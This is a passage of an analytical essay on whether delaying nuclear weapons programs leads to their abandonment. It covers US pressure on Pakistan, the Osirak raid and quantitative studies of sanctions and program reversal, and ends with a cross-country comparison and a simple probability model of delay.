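President Carter's officials hoped to persuade Bhutto to give up the reprocessing plant that Pakistan was buying from France. In April 1977 Warren Christopher of the State Department proposed offering him fighter aircraft, economic aid and a secure supply of reactor fuel in return, but Carter doubted much of the package. In July the army overthrew Bhutto, and General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq took power. The United States quietly cut off development aid in September. The French government, under American pressure and increasingly worried about the sale, proposed altering the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium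 that would not work in a bomb. Zia refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they withdrew from the sale. Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August 1978.

CIA analysts had predicted in April that without the French plant, the odds of Pakistan attempting any nuclear explosive would "sharply diminish". South Korea's experience made this a reasonable guess. But Pakistan's buyers were already collecting parts for a different kind of plant.

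### The move to centrifuges

A.Q. Khan, who later sold centrifuges to Libya, had brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands. His buyers looked for industrial parts that also had civil uses, which the exporters' control lists mostly left out. One was the inverter, which regulates a centrifuge's speed. British officials noticed the purchases too late to stop a shipment, and Pakistani engineers then learned to make inverters themselves.

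American intelligence analysts had been watching for plutonium. In 1974 they thought it "highly unlikely" that a country could build a secret centrifuge plant without their seeing some sign of it, but they did not discuss whether the sign might come too late. Some also doubted that Pakistan had the skill to enrich uranium.

In November 1978 Britain and the United States began asking other exporting countries to refuse Pakistan's orders. American diplomats made about 300 formal requests over the next three years, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. They wanted to force Pakistan to make the parts at home, where it was short of engineers and managers. They stopped a supply of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and part of an order for bellows from France, though 1,000 bellows got through. In August 1981 Richard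 Williamson, an official at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported that the tighter controls had set enrichment back by two years.

Williamson's estimate is a rare attempt to quantify delay, but it came from the agency that helped run the campaign. He also thought the campaign had worked better against enrichment than against reprocessing, but the long-term results were the reverse. The French reprocessing plant at Chashma remained an empty shell for decades, while the centrifuge plant at Kahuta went on to produce weapons-grade uranium.

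Pakistan also had help from China, which the United States could not pressure as it had pressured France. According to press reports from 2009, this help began in 1976. American officials did not know about it in 1978, and even considered asking China to help restrain Pakistan.

### What the United States could threaten

Pakistan had much less to lose than South Korea, which depended on American troops and on loans for its reactors. When the Carter administration briefly resumed aid to Pakistan in October 1978, it was ready to approve $37 million for development and $40 million for food, and was considering another $40 million. The next month, officials advising the secretary of state wrote that even increased aid would never give the United States "decisive leverage" over Pakistan's nuclear program.

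On 6 April 1979 the United States announced that it had suspended aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment, which barred aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology without safeguards. Pakistan kept working on its centrifuge plant. Canada had followed the American lead over South Korea, but the other suppliers did not do so over Pakistan. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on proliferation, toured European capitals that autumn and found little enthusiasm for threatening Pakistan. The French thought they had done enough by giving up their sale of a reprocessing plant.

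The American ambassador in Islamabad, Arthur Hummel, had warned in March that export controls would only "buy time". He thought only a security guarantee against India would meet Pakistan's needs. Two senior State Department officials proposed a $290 million package of military and economic aid, but their colleagues rejected it, partly because Congress would never pay a country so plainly building a bomb. In June India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, told the American ambassador in New Delhi that if Pakistan exploded a bomb he would act at once "to smash it". The United States had never promised to protect Pakistan from India, so it could not threaten to withdraw its protection, as it could with Park.

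The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 gave Pakistan leverage over the United States, which needed its territory to supply the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that the Americans would set the nuclear issue aside for now, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Carter offered Zia $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration obtained a five-year waiver of the Symington amendment from Congress, as the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) explains.

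President Ronald Reagan still set limits. On 7 December 1982 he told Zia not to assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards or reprocess fuel without them. According to the National Security Archive's account, the list left out enrichment, which was the route Pakistan was using. Reagan did not ask for a limit on enrichment until September 1984, in a letter asking Pakistan to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) published the letter for the first time. Kenneth Adelman, the director of ACDA, wanted Reagan to say explicitly that he would cut off aid if Pakistan exceeded the limit, but the letter made no such threat.

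In July 1987 American customs officers arrested a Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, who was trying to buy maraging steel for centrifuges. The next month a senior State Department official told Zia that Pakistan had enriched uranium to more than 90 percent at Kahuta. Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word, and Reagan continued the aid to Pakistan.

The Afghan war therefore makes Pakistan an imperfect test of whether delay can end a program. For most of the 1980s the United States tried to slow the program and prevent a test explosion but no longer seriously tried to end it, so no one can say what ten years of delay combined with steady pressure would have done. But the pressure of 1977 to 1979 had failed before the invasion, and in March 1979 an American working group rated the chances of success as "poor". The waiver made the program safer for Zia, but he would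 probably have continued without it.

### When Pakistan could build a bomb

Zia never announced a weapon, so the dates have to come largely from what American officials believed at the time.

| Date of document | American assessment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | No weapon before 1980, and then only with extensive foreign help | National Security Archive |
| December 1975 | A device as early as 1978, if Pakistan gets a reprocessing plant | National Security Archive |
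| April 1978 | Even a very crude device "probably many years away" | National Security Archive |
| January 1979 | A test with enriched uranium by 1983, more likely 1984 | National Security Archive |
| June 1981 | Probably able to make a workable device, but without enough material for a test until 1983 | Wilson Center |
| August 1984 | Significant quantities of weapons material at least two years away | Burr |
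| August 1987 | Enrichment above 90 percent achieved | National Security Archive |

Albright, whom the National Security Archive cites, later wrote that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983, and that over the next two years it tested a device without a nuclear explosion to see whether the parts worked. This conflicts with the 1984 assessment, but the Americans had underestimated Pakistan before. The safest estimate is that Pakistan became able to build a weapon between 1983 and 1987. It first set off a nuclear explosion in 1998, days after India's own tests, according to Dawn's *US found Zia-ul-Haq most patriotic liar on nukes, reveal declassified memos*.

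If Williamson's estimate of a two-year delay is right, Pakistan would have reached that point between 1981 and 1985 without the delay. In the notation of the two tests, $B + D$ is roughly known, but there is no $P$. A longer delay would only have postponed the bomb further, unless a later government had decided to give it up.

Pakistan had two good opportunities for such a change. When Zia overthrew Bhutto in 1977, CIA analysts believed the new military government gave the nuclear program a lower priority, but they were mistaken. Zia had Bhutto hanged in April 1979 but continued the nuclear program.

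Zia died in a plane crash in August 1988. With the Afghan war winding down, MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) predicted that the next American president would look much more closely at Pakistan's nuclear ambitions. An elected civilian government took office in Pakistan that December, but the program continued. A 1985 law had made American aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), President George H. W. Bush certified this until October 1990, when he concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb. The United States then cut off aid, but Pakistan kept its weapons.

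In South Africa and Brazil, new presidents wanted trade and foreign acceptance, and the nuclear programs made both harder to get. Pakistan's rulers disagreed about much, but they all saw India as a threat. State Department officials said in 1978 that Pakistan's fear of India was "undiminished" by the loss of the French plant.

South Korea and Pakistan differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a single cause. The centrifuges were probably decisive in the short run. Without them, the loss of the French sale would have left Pakistan's weapon designers with no prospect of fissile material, like South Korea's in 1976. Fear of India explains why successive governments kept paying for the centrifuges even after Pakistan lost American aid.

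### The raid on Osirak

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq the Osirak research reactor, but Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. Many politicians have since cited the raid as proof that force can cause a decisive delay. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that it delayed Iraq just long enough. Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and the sanctions and inspections that followed kept him from ever getting one.

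Pollack's argument fits $B < P < B + D$, with the war of 1991 as $P$. It holds only if Iraq would have had a bomb before 1991 had the reactor survived. Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraq would not have had one. Estimates of the reactor's potential plutonium output ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (the Israelis), and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5. French technicians worked at the site, and to divert enough plutonium for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without anyone noticing. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

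After the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret program. According to Reiter, the nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in both staff and funding. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because Jafar thought that leaving would reveal its intentions. Inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the secret program continued elsewhere.

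Jeremy Tamsett defends the raid on different grounds, arguing that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which posed technical problems its engineers had not solved by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above the other estimates.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but left Iraq with a harder and slower way to get fissile material. Reiter instead dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979, before the raid. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose truthfulness other Iraqis have disputed, so Braut-Hegghammer's account is safer to rely on for this point.

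She also writes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 war interrupted the work. That seems to overstate Iraq's progress. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, and its weapon design was unfinished. Jafar thought the centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994, and Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Still, Saddam had shown no sign of wanting to stop, and Iraq would probably have had a bomb by the late 1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait and provoked the war.

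Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, accepts that air strikes can delay a weapons program, but asks "to what end?" She argues that strikes may be counterproductive unless the attacked country's security fears are also addressed. Hummel had reached a similar view of export controls in Pakistan. The leaders of Pakistan and Iraq still had reasons to want a bomb and another way to obtain the material for it, so the delay did not lead them to give up. If the years Iraq lost after the Osirak raid made any difference, it was because Saddam invaded Kuwait before his engineers had finished, which the raid's planners could not have counted on.

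## What studies of many weapons programs find

Pakistan and South Korea differed in too many ways for a comparison of the two to settle what ends a weapons program. Political scientists have therefore put every known program into one dataset and looked for patterns. Many count in country-years, so Pakistan in 1978 and Pakistan in 1979 are separate observations. For each year, they record what other governments did and whether the program grew, shrank or ended. Their results agree fairly well on what keeps governments from starting a program, but much less on what makes them stop one.

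### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

Since the late 1970s, American sanctions have rarely stopped a program already under way. The political scientist Nicholas Miller accepts this in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), but argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from starting one. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the United States began to impose them regularly. A government that depended on American trade or protection could now foresee what it would lose by starting a weapons program. The governments that went ahead anyway were inward-looking regimes with little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions on them mostly failed.

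Suppose twenty governments want a bomb and fifteen of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions keeps twelve of the fifteen from starting, so only eight programs begin. The United States sanctions all eight, and one government gives up. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of one in eight, although the threat prevented twelve programs. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the count includes only governments that the threat had already failed to deter.

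Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and found support for it. Because deterred programs can't be observed, he has to infer deterrence from a fall in the number of new programs. At about the time of that fall, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had just formed and more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either could have discouraged some of the same governments.

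Miller's case studies are South Korea and Taiwan, which had both started weapons programs before Congress acted. They are good evidence that dependent governments yield to American threats, but weaker evidence that such governments never start programs. Park's decision in 1977 to restart work on missiles but not on warheads is closer to what Miller describes.

Libya fits the other half of his argument poorly, because sanctions gave Gaddafi a lasting reason to seek a settlement. Taiwan also gave up an active effort in 1988 under an American threat. The United States did not have to carry out that threat, so the case would not appear on a list of imposed sanctions.

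### Latency and the cost of giving up

Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, studied the starting and stopping of weapons programs together. They objected that earlier work treated proliferation as one-way, when governments can also turn back. They therefore used a multistate model, which places each country in one of several stages, such as having no program, pursuing a weapon, owning one or having given up. The model estimates the chance of each move between stages separately.

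Jones had helped to introduce this method to political scientists. Metzger and Jones, in *Surviving Phases*, describe the central quantity as a hazard rate, the risk at a given moment that a particular move will happen. In a common version of such models, the hazard of move $q$ after time $t$ is

$$h_q(t) = h_{q0}(t)\,e^{\beta_q x}.$$

Here $h_{q0}(t)$ is the baseline risk, $x$ is a feature of the country, and $\beta_q$ measures how strongly that feature affects this move. If $\beta_q$ is 0.7, adding one unit of $x$ roughly doubles the risk. Because each move has its own $\beta_q$, the same feature can make a country more likely to start a program and more likely to drop it. A model with a single yes-or-no outcome would combine the two effects into one number, and they might cancel out.

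Mattiacci and Jones found that countries with more nuclear latency were more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but if they had programs, they were also more likely to reverse them. They argue that a government that keeps its engineers and enrichment plants can restart later, so it gives up less by stopping now.

If countries find it easier to stop when they keep some latency, then supply-side controls, which keep latency low, make a bomb less likely but also make stopping harder to accept. The individual cases are mixed. Brazil and South Africa kept their enrichment technology or material when they gave up the military purpose, as the theory predicts. South Korea and Libya stopped with almost no latency, and their poor progress was one reason stopping was easy. The statistical result could also have another explanation, since countries with advanced nuclear industries tend to be richer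 and trade more, which gives them other reasons to stop.

Second, according to Mattiacci and Jones, the nonproliferation regime (the treaties and institutions built around the NPT) discourages states without a program from pursuing or acquiring weapons, but makes states that already have a program less likely to reverse it. Miller's selection effect could explain this result. If the treaty deters governments with only a mild interest in the bomb, those that start anyway will be harder to dissuade, even if the treaty did not make them more determined. Governments may also be reluctant to give up a program because inspections would make it harder to restart in secret.

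### Threats, rewards and new leaders

Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) examines what outsiders can offer or threaten once a program exists. Mehta assembled data on all states that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity, recording over time the political, military and economic rewards that other governments offered each state, along with economic and military punishments. She added case studies of India, Iran and North Korea.

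Her main conclusion is that reversal is most likely when a government faces the threat of sanctions, can expect rewards for stopping, and knows that military force remains possible. The rewards matter partly because they let a leader save face and hold off opponents at home. These rewards have included economic aid, civil nuclear assistance and sometimes security guarantees.

Mehta also examined changes of leader, which she treats mainly as a condition that affects whether offers work. Her statistical tests support this. In Iran, she argues, the election of President Hassan Rouhani made it possible for American and other inducements to lead to the 2015 agreement. In her account, a change of leader helps end a program only if somebody has an offer ready when the new leader arrives. South Africa fits only loosely, since de Klerk decided to disarm without a specific foreign offer, though he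 expected better relations to follow.

Mehta's case for force is harder to assess. In a review of her book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Vivek Thangam points out that fear of attack is one reason governments want nuclear weapons. Frequent threats may therefore lead a country to start a program and later to give it up, and a study that looks only at existing programs will record only the second effect. He also objects that Mehta codes sanctions as either present or absent, so a travel ban on a few officials counts the same as an embargo on a whole industry.

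The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. According to the publisher's summary of Mehta's book, roughly three times as many countries have given up their nuclear pursuit or their weapons as have kept arsenals. By Bleek's figures, more than half of the states that launched a program got a bomb, so the reversals must include states that only explored the idea. Mehta also describes Iran as having renounced its nuclear ambitions in 2015, which overstates what the agreement achieved, since Iran kept its enrichment plants.

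In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics takes a much less favourable view of coercion. The study combined fourteen datasets covering 1945 to 2012 to compare ten policies, including sanctions, military threats, foreign aid and civil nuclear cooperation agreements. It measured whether, in the following year, a country expanded its enrichment and reprocessing capacity by opening or enlarging a plant, or reduced it by closing or shrinking one. This measure picks up temporary changes that a study of final outcomes would miss, such as Iran's freeze in 2003 and its resumption of work in 2005.

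Reductions were rare, occurring in 77 of the 954 country-years in the basic comparison, or about 8 percent. They followed 12 percent of the years with a nuclear cooperation agreement and 5 percent of the years without one. Expansions followed 23 percent of the years with an explicit military threat and 14 percent of the others. But only 26 years had such threats, so the higher rate amounts to six expansions, when the lower rate would have produced about four.

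Petrovics then used a regression to separate the policies' effects from one another and from changes over time. Petrovics's earlier presentation, *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, used a different model and left out the five original nuclear powers. The table shows the factor by which each policy multiplied the odds of an expansion or a reduction, compared with no change. The paper reports these results as logarithms, which the table converts into odds.

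| Policy | Expansion (paper) | Reduction (paper) | Expansion (presentation) | Reduction (presentation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 1.1, not significant | 1.3, not significant | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Military dispute or use of force | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | 1.2, not significant | 1.8 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Increased diplomatic ties | 1.2, not significant | 1.2, not significant | 4.7 | 9.2 |

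Petrovics concludes that coercive policies carry the greatest risk of speeding up a program, and that lasting cooperation works best. The paper's regression supports only part of this. Among the coercive policies, only military disputes significantly raised the odds of an expansion, and they raised the odds of a reduction even more. The estimates for nuclear sanctions and explicit threats were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. In the earlier presentation, sanctions seemed to raise the odds of an expansion, but cooperation agreements also raised them, by a factor of more than five.

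The military result is weak evidence about the effects of bombing nuclear plants. About three-quarters of the country-years (706 of 954) included a military dispute, so the category must be mostly ordinary clashes. The best-known attack, on the Osirak reactor, would not count as a reduction because the measure covers only enrichment and reprocessing.

A larger problem is that the basic comparison includes the five original nuclear powers. By Petrovics's country counts, all the other states together had only 45 years with a reduction, so at least 32 of the 77 such years in the comparison must belong to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. An enrichment plant closure in one of these countries counts the same as one in Libya. But the United States can close a plant and keep thousands of weapons, so we can learn little from such closures about how to persuade a government to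 give up its first bomb.

Petrovics also used the estimates to calculate that, in Iran in 2005, a package combining a limited defence agreement, nuclear cooperation and closer diplomatic ties would have raised the odds of a reduction by more than 40 percent compared with no agreement. Only nuclear cooperation had a statistically significant effect of its own in the regression, so this figure is best treated as an illustration.

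Both analyses concern short-term effects, and Petrovics acknowledges that sanctions may take longer to work as their costs build up. Libya gave up its program eleven years after its first offer to negotiate. A method that compares one year's policy with the next year's plants cannot detect the effect of a delay that matters only when a new president takes office a decade later.

### Whether export controls can still cause delay

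Supply-side controls work only while a program cannot make what it is unable to buy. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this period has largely passed. He thinks nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that exporters can control.

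Kemp's evidence is a historical study of 21 centrifuge programs. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, he found that lack of access to technology had once held such programs back but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and he thinks many or most developing countries could now match those resources. The machines they needed had stayed the same while their industries had improved.

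Brazil's navy fits this account well, since it learned to make its own rotors and steel. Pakistan fits less well because its engineers could make some parts but bought many others abroad. Kemp allows for a few exceptions, such as Libya and Iraq, where he thinks controls can make things harder for a government that already struggles to organise research, according to Nextgov. He does not want to abolish controls, because he thinks they still help to restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

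A count of centrifuge programs is good evidence of what engineers can do, but it omits much of what slows a weapons program. After building one working centrifuge, a government still has to build thousands and keep them running, and then it needs a weapon design. Iraq had one working machine in August 1990 and expected the rest to take three or four more years. Kemp's finding also cannot show whether leaders lose interest during such a wait.

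In *Frustration and Delay*, the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch examines the secondary effects of supply-side controls. These effects matter because a control can fail to keep a technology out of a country and still affect what the government does next. Koch has argued elsewhere that a weapons program is best understood as a series of decisions to speed up or turn back, which leaders make as their resources and security change. If so, each setback gives them a chance to reconsider.

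Kemp and Koch therefore study different things, and evidence that many states can build centrifuges does not refute the idea that frustration affects leaders. South Korea's engineers might eventually have built a reprocessing plant, but Park judged them by their record in 1976. In Argentina the secondary effect was the opposite, as officials responded to an American export law by proposing a secret enrichment plant.

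Research on civil nuclear assistance is just as divided. Miller's article on civil nuclear energy surveys studies that found states were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons if they had more nuclear cooperation agreements, had received sensitive assistance or had greater latent capacity. Yet Petrovics found that such agreements made a reduction in a weapons program more likely. These results are less contradictory than they look, because many of the earlier studies included states with no weapons program, while Petrovics studied states that already had one. If cooperation increases latent capacity, the findings of Mattiacci and Jones suggest it would have both effects.

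Miller found that states with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and that among states with weapons programs, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed. He attributes this partly to the foreign scrutiny that reactors attract. Technical help and foreign scrutiny tend to come together, so a researcher who measures only one may credit it with the effects of the other.

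### Few cases and uncertain dates

All of these studies rest on a small number of decisions. Only seven of Bleek's states launched a program and never got a bomb. Counting each year of a program separately makes the sample look much larger, but a twenty-year program that ended contains only one final decision to stop, and its other nineteen years resemble one another. Statisticians can adjust for this resemblance, but the sample still has few countries.

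The dates are uncertain as well. Sources disagree on whether South Africa's program began in 1974, 1977 or 1978. South Korea's program counts as a reversal under the leader who started it if a researcher dates its end to 1976, but as a reversal under a new leader if the researcher chooses 1981. Since there are so few reversals, a choice like this can affect any estimate of how much new leaders matter.

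Secrecy makes these errors worse for some programs than for others. Researchers know most about programs that inspectors examined or that governments later admitted, as in South Africa and Libya. If a government quietly explored building a bomb and dropped the idea, the case may never enter the dataset. It is also misleading to count a year as one in which foreign governments chose to do nothing if they had not yet discovered the program.

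Outsiders also choose which programs to pressure, and their choices can bias the results. If the United States mostly threatens governments that depend on it, its threats will seem more effective than they would be against others, and South Korea's response would be a poor basis for predicting Pakistan's. But outsiders also react most strongly to programs that are advancing quickly, which makes pressure seem less effective than it is. The United States suspended aid to Pakistan in April 1979, when Pakistan was already building its centrifuge plant. If the plant opened soon afterwards, a dataset would show sanctions followed by an expansion, even though the expansion had caused the sanctions. Petrovics measures the outcome a year later, but this does not remove the problem, because enrichment plants take several years to build.

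The causes may also have changed over time. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that most studies assume the same factors have driven proliferation since 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to get and the treaty regime did not exist at first. Kaplow instead trains statistical models on a moving window of years, a technique borrowed from machine learning. This is sensible, but each window contains even fewer programs than the full record.

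Some researchers compare case histories instead. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, does this for decisions to start and to abandon programs, and concludes that Sagan challenged the traditional security explanation but did not displace it. Researchers using this method can explain a doubtful date rather than reduce it to a single number, but the choice of cases and the weight given to each motive depend more on the author's judgement.

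A single doubtful case, such as Argentina, can change the results. Suppose a list like Bleek's has seventeen launched programs, and Argentina's is one of seven that ended without a bomb. A researcher who accepts that nobody in power there considered a weapon would remove it, which would lower the share of programs that ended without a bomb from 41 percent to 38. Removing Brazil as well would lower it to 33 percent. If four of the original seven, including these two, had ended after a change of leader, removing both would lower the share that ended after such a change from 57 percent to 40.

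Recoding Argentina would also change which theories the case supports. If Argentina had latency and gave up a weapons program, it fits Mattiacci and Jones's finding on reversal. If it had latency but never pursued a bomb, it counts against their other finding. In Miller's theory, a weapons program that began with the secret plant of 1978 would be a failure of deterrence just after Congress had passed its new law. If there was no weapons program, Argentina becomes one of the states that never started one, though the American threat would have had little to do with that.

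## When delay turned into prevention: the cases compared

There are too few programs for statistical studies to settle much, but comparing the eight countries directly can rule out some general claims. Scholars dispute whether the Argentine and Brazilian programs in the table had a military purpose.

| Country | How far the program got | Main source of delay | Political change | Security guarantee | How it ended | Capability that remained |
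|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Early warhead design, no source of plutonium | Suppliers' refusals under American pressure; a weak laboratory | None in 1976; new ruler in 1980 | Yes, though the United States threatened it | Park suspended it in 1976; Chun scrapped the rest in 1981 | Engineers, and later a large civil nuclear industry |
| Taiwan | Computer design work, a research reactor, an unfinished separation plant | Blocked purchases of reprocessing plants; the 1977 shutdown | New president in January 1988 | By treaty until 1980 | The United States forced a shutdown in 1988 | Power reactors and trained staff, but no plutonium reactor |
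| South Africa | Six complete devices | Faults in its own enrichment plant and weapon engineering | New president in 1989, then the end of white rule | No | De Klerk had the weapons dismantled in 1990–91 | Highly enriched uranium under inspection |
| Argentina | A secret enrichment plant | Export restrictions; lack of money | Elected government in 1983 | No new one | Mutual inspection from 1991 | Enrichment under inspection |
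| Brazil | Uranium enriched to 20 percent, test shafts | Export restrictions; lack of money; competing military projects | Civilian rule in 1985, Collor in 1990 | No new one | Collor gave up nuclear explosives in 1990 | Enrichment under inspection |
| Libya | Nine linked centrifuges, never used with uranium | Weak institutions; the UN embargo | None | Requested, not given | Gaddafi agreed to give it up in 2003 | Very little |
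| Pakistan | Able to build a weapon between 1983 and 1987 | Export controls; loss of the French plant | Coup in 1977, elected government in 1988 | None against India | It did not end | A nuclear arsenal |
| Iraq | One working centrifuge, unfinished weapon design | The raid on Osirak; a harder route to fissile material | None before the 1991 war | No | War, then sanctions and inspections | Experienced scientists |

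### Where delay made a difference

None of the eight countries clearly passes both tests for whether delay led to the end of its weapons program. The first test is that the delay left time for a political change, and the second is that the country would have built the bomb before that change if it had not been delayed.

Taiwan comes closest, because the blocked sales kept it short of plutonium until 1988, but none of its rulers is known to have wanted a finished bomb. If General Hau had taken power after Chiang's death and ordered a bomb, the lack of plutonium would have mattered a great deal.

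In South Korea, the obstruction mattered because it helped persuade Park to stop, not because of the years it added to his program. People who argue for buying time, by contrast, usually have in mind a program that is still unfinished when a less interested leader takes over.

Libya's program was failing anyway, so the embargo probably didn't change the outcome. South Korea's weapons laboratory was also doing badly, though it could draw on far more capable industry and universities.

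Delay failed to prevent the bomb in South Africa and Pakistan, for different reasons. In South Africa, the president who wanted to disarm took office slightly too late. In Pakistan, no government wanted to stop, so a few more years of export controls would only have postponed the bomb.

The evidence does not settle the other three cases. Nobody can say when Brazil would have had an explosive without foreign restrictions, and if Argentina's leaders never wanted one, there was no bomb to delay. Scholars disagree about what the Osirak raid delayed in Iraq. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that the raid set off the weapons program, there was not yet a program for it to delay.

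### New leaders, guarantees and changes of regime

The explanation that a new leader ended the program fits South Africa and Brazil well. It fits Taiwan in part. Lee accepted the American terms, but the Americans had decided to act before he took office. It fits Argentina only if Argentina had a weapons program to end. It does not fit South Korea in 1976 or Libya in 2003, where the same rulers who had pursued the bomb stopped the effort.

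*Denuclearization*, a study in a student journal, compares Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. All three had a stable security environment when they gave up their programs, and the study finds that the change of leader was critical in each case. But it includes only countries that reversed after a new leader arrived, so it can't show how often new leaders continue a program. In Taiwan, South Africa, Brazil and Pakistan, the leader changed at least eight times during nuclear work, and the work ended after only three of those changes. P. W. Botha continued Vorster's program, Chiang Ching-kuo continued his father's, and Zia continued Bhutto's after having him hanged.

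Security guarantees explain even less. South Korea had one before it started its program, so having a guarantee can't have made it stop. The American promise mattered there mainly because the United States could threaten to withdraw it. Taiwan gave up its work eight years after its treaty lapsed, and South Africa and Libya gave up theirs without a guarantee. Pakistan might have been the best test of reassurance, but the United States never offered it a guarantee against India.

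Argentina and Brazil are the best examples of reversal after a change of regime, because civilian governments opened the plants that generals had kept secret. But scholars doubt that either country had a weapons program, which weakens the evidence for the theory. South Africa fits only loosely, because de Klerk disarmed while the white minority still ruled, though he expected its rule to end. Taiwan became a full democracy only after the shutdown, and South Korea and Libya reversed under dictators. Pakistan went from civilian to military rule in 1977 and back in 1988, and built centrifuges under both. In Iraq, the nuclear program ended more than ten years before Saddam's regime fell.

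Farago argues that domestic politics and international norms affect nuclear decisions but that security concerns shape both, which helps explain why changes of leader and regime have such mixed results. A new president in Brazil could drop a project that had little to do with defence, while a new government in Pakistan still faced India. Farago also warns the United States not to rely on democracy or norms alone to keep threatened allies from seeking the bomb. The South Korean polls support the warning, since a majority in a well-established democracy now favours nuclear weapons.

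In each reversal, the government also wanted something from abroad and reached a point where it could not have both that and the program. Park needed reactor loans, Taiwan depended on American arms and fuel, de Klerk and Collor wanted trade and investment, and Gaddafi wanted an end to sanctions. Pakistan wanted American aid, but during the Afghan war it could have the aid and keep its centrifuges. By the time the United States made it choose, in 1990, Pakistan could already build a bomb. This explanation is easier to fit to past cases than to use for prediction, because it is hard to know beforehand what a ruler will value more than a weapon.

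### A simple model of delay

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from the cases. Suppose there is a constant chance per year, the reversal rate $h$, that a program's leaders give it up. The program needs $T$ more years to produce a weapon, and outsiders add $D$ years. The chance that it ends before a weapon is

$$1 - \exp(-h(T + D)).$$

The term $\exp(-h(T + D))$ is the chance that the program survives all those years. The table assumes the program has five years of work left.

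| Situation | Reversal rate per year | Years until a weapon | Chance that the program ends first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5% | 5 | 22% |
| Two years of delay | 5% | 7 | 30% |
| Ten years of delay | 5% | 15 | 53% |
| Two years of delay, and the government reacts by digging in | 2.5% | 7 | 16% |
| Ten years of delay, and the government reacts by digging in | 2.5% | 15 | 31% |

In this example, ten years of delay more than doubles the chance that a program ends without a bomb. Of every hundred delayed programs, 53 end without one, but 22 of those would have ended in the first five years anyway. Crediting the delay for all 53 would therefore be wrong about four times in ten.

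Delay can also provoke a government into holding on to its program. If this halves the reversal rate for the whole fifteen years, the chance falls from 53 to 31 percent, which is still better than no delay. The delay backfires only if the new rate is below

$$\frac{hT}{T + D} = \frac{0.05 \times 5}{15} \approx 1.7\%.$$

For a delay of two years, the same formula gives about 3.6 percent. A short delay therefore backfires much more easily than a long one, and halving the reversal rate is enough to make a short delay worse than doing nothing. Outsiders seldom know how long a delay they will get. Williamson thought that several hundred diplomatic requests had delayed Pakistan by two years.

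The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. A ruler might instead refuse ever to give up the program and die in eight years, leaving a successor with an even chance of ending it at once. If the bomb needs five more years of work, a two-year delay achieves nothing, because the bomb is ready in year seven. A four-year delay raises the chance that the program ends before the bomb is ready from zero to 50 percent. Further delay adds nothing until the next succession. South Africa missed such a date by a year or two, and nobody planning an embargo in the 1970s could have known when it would come.

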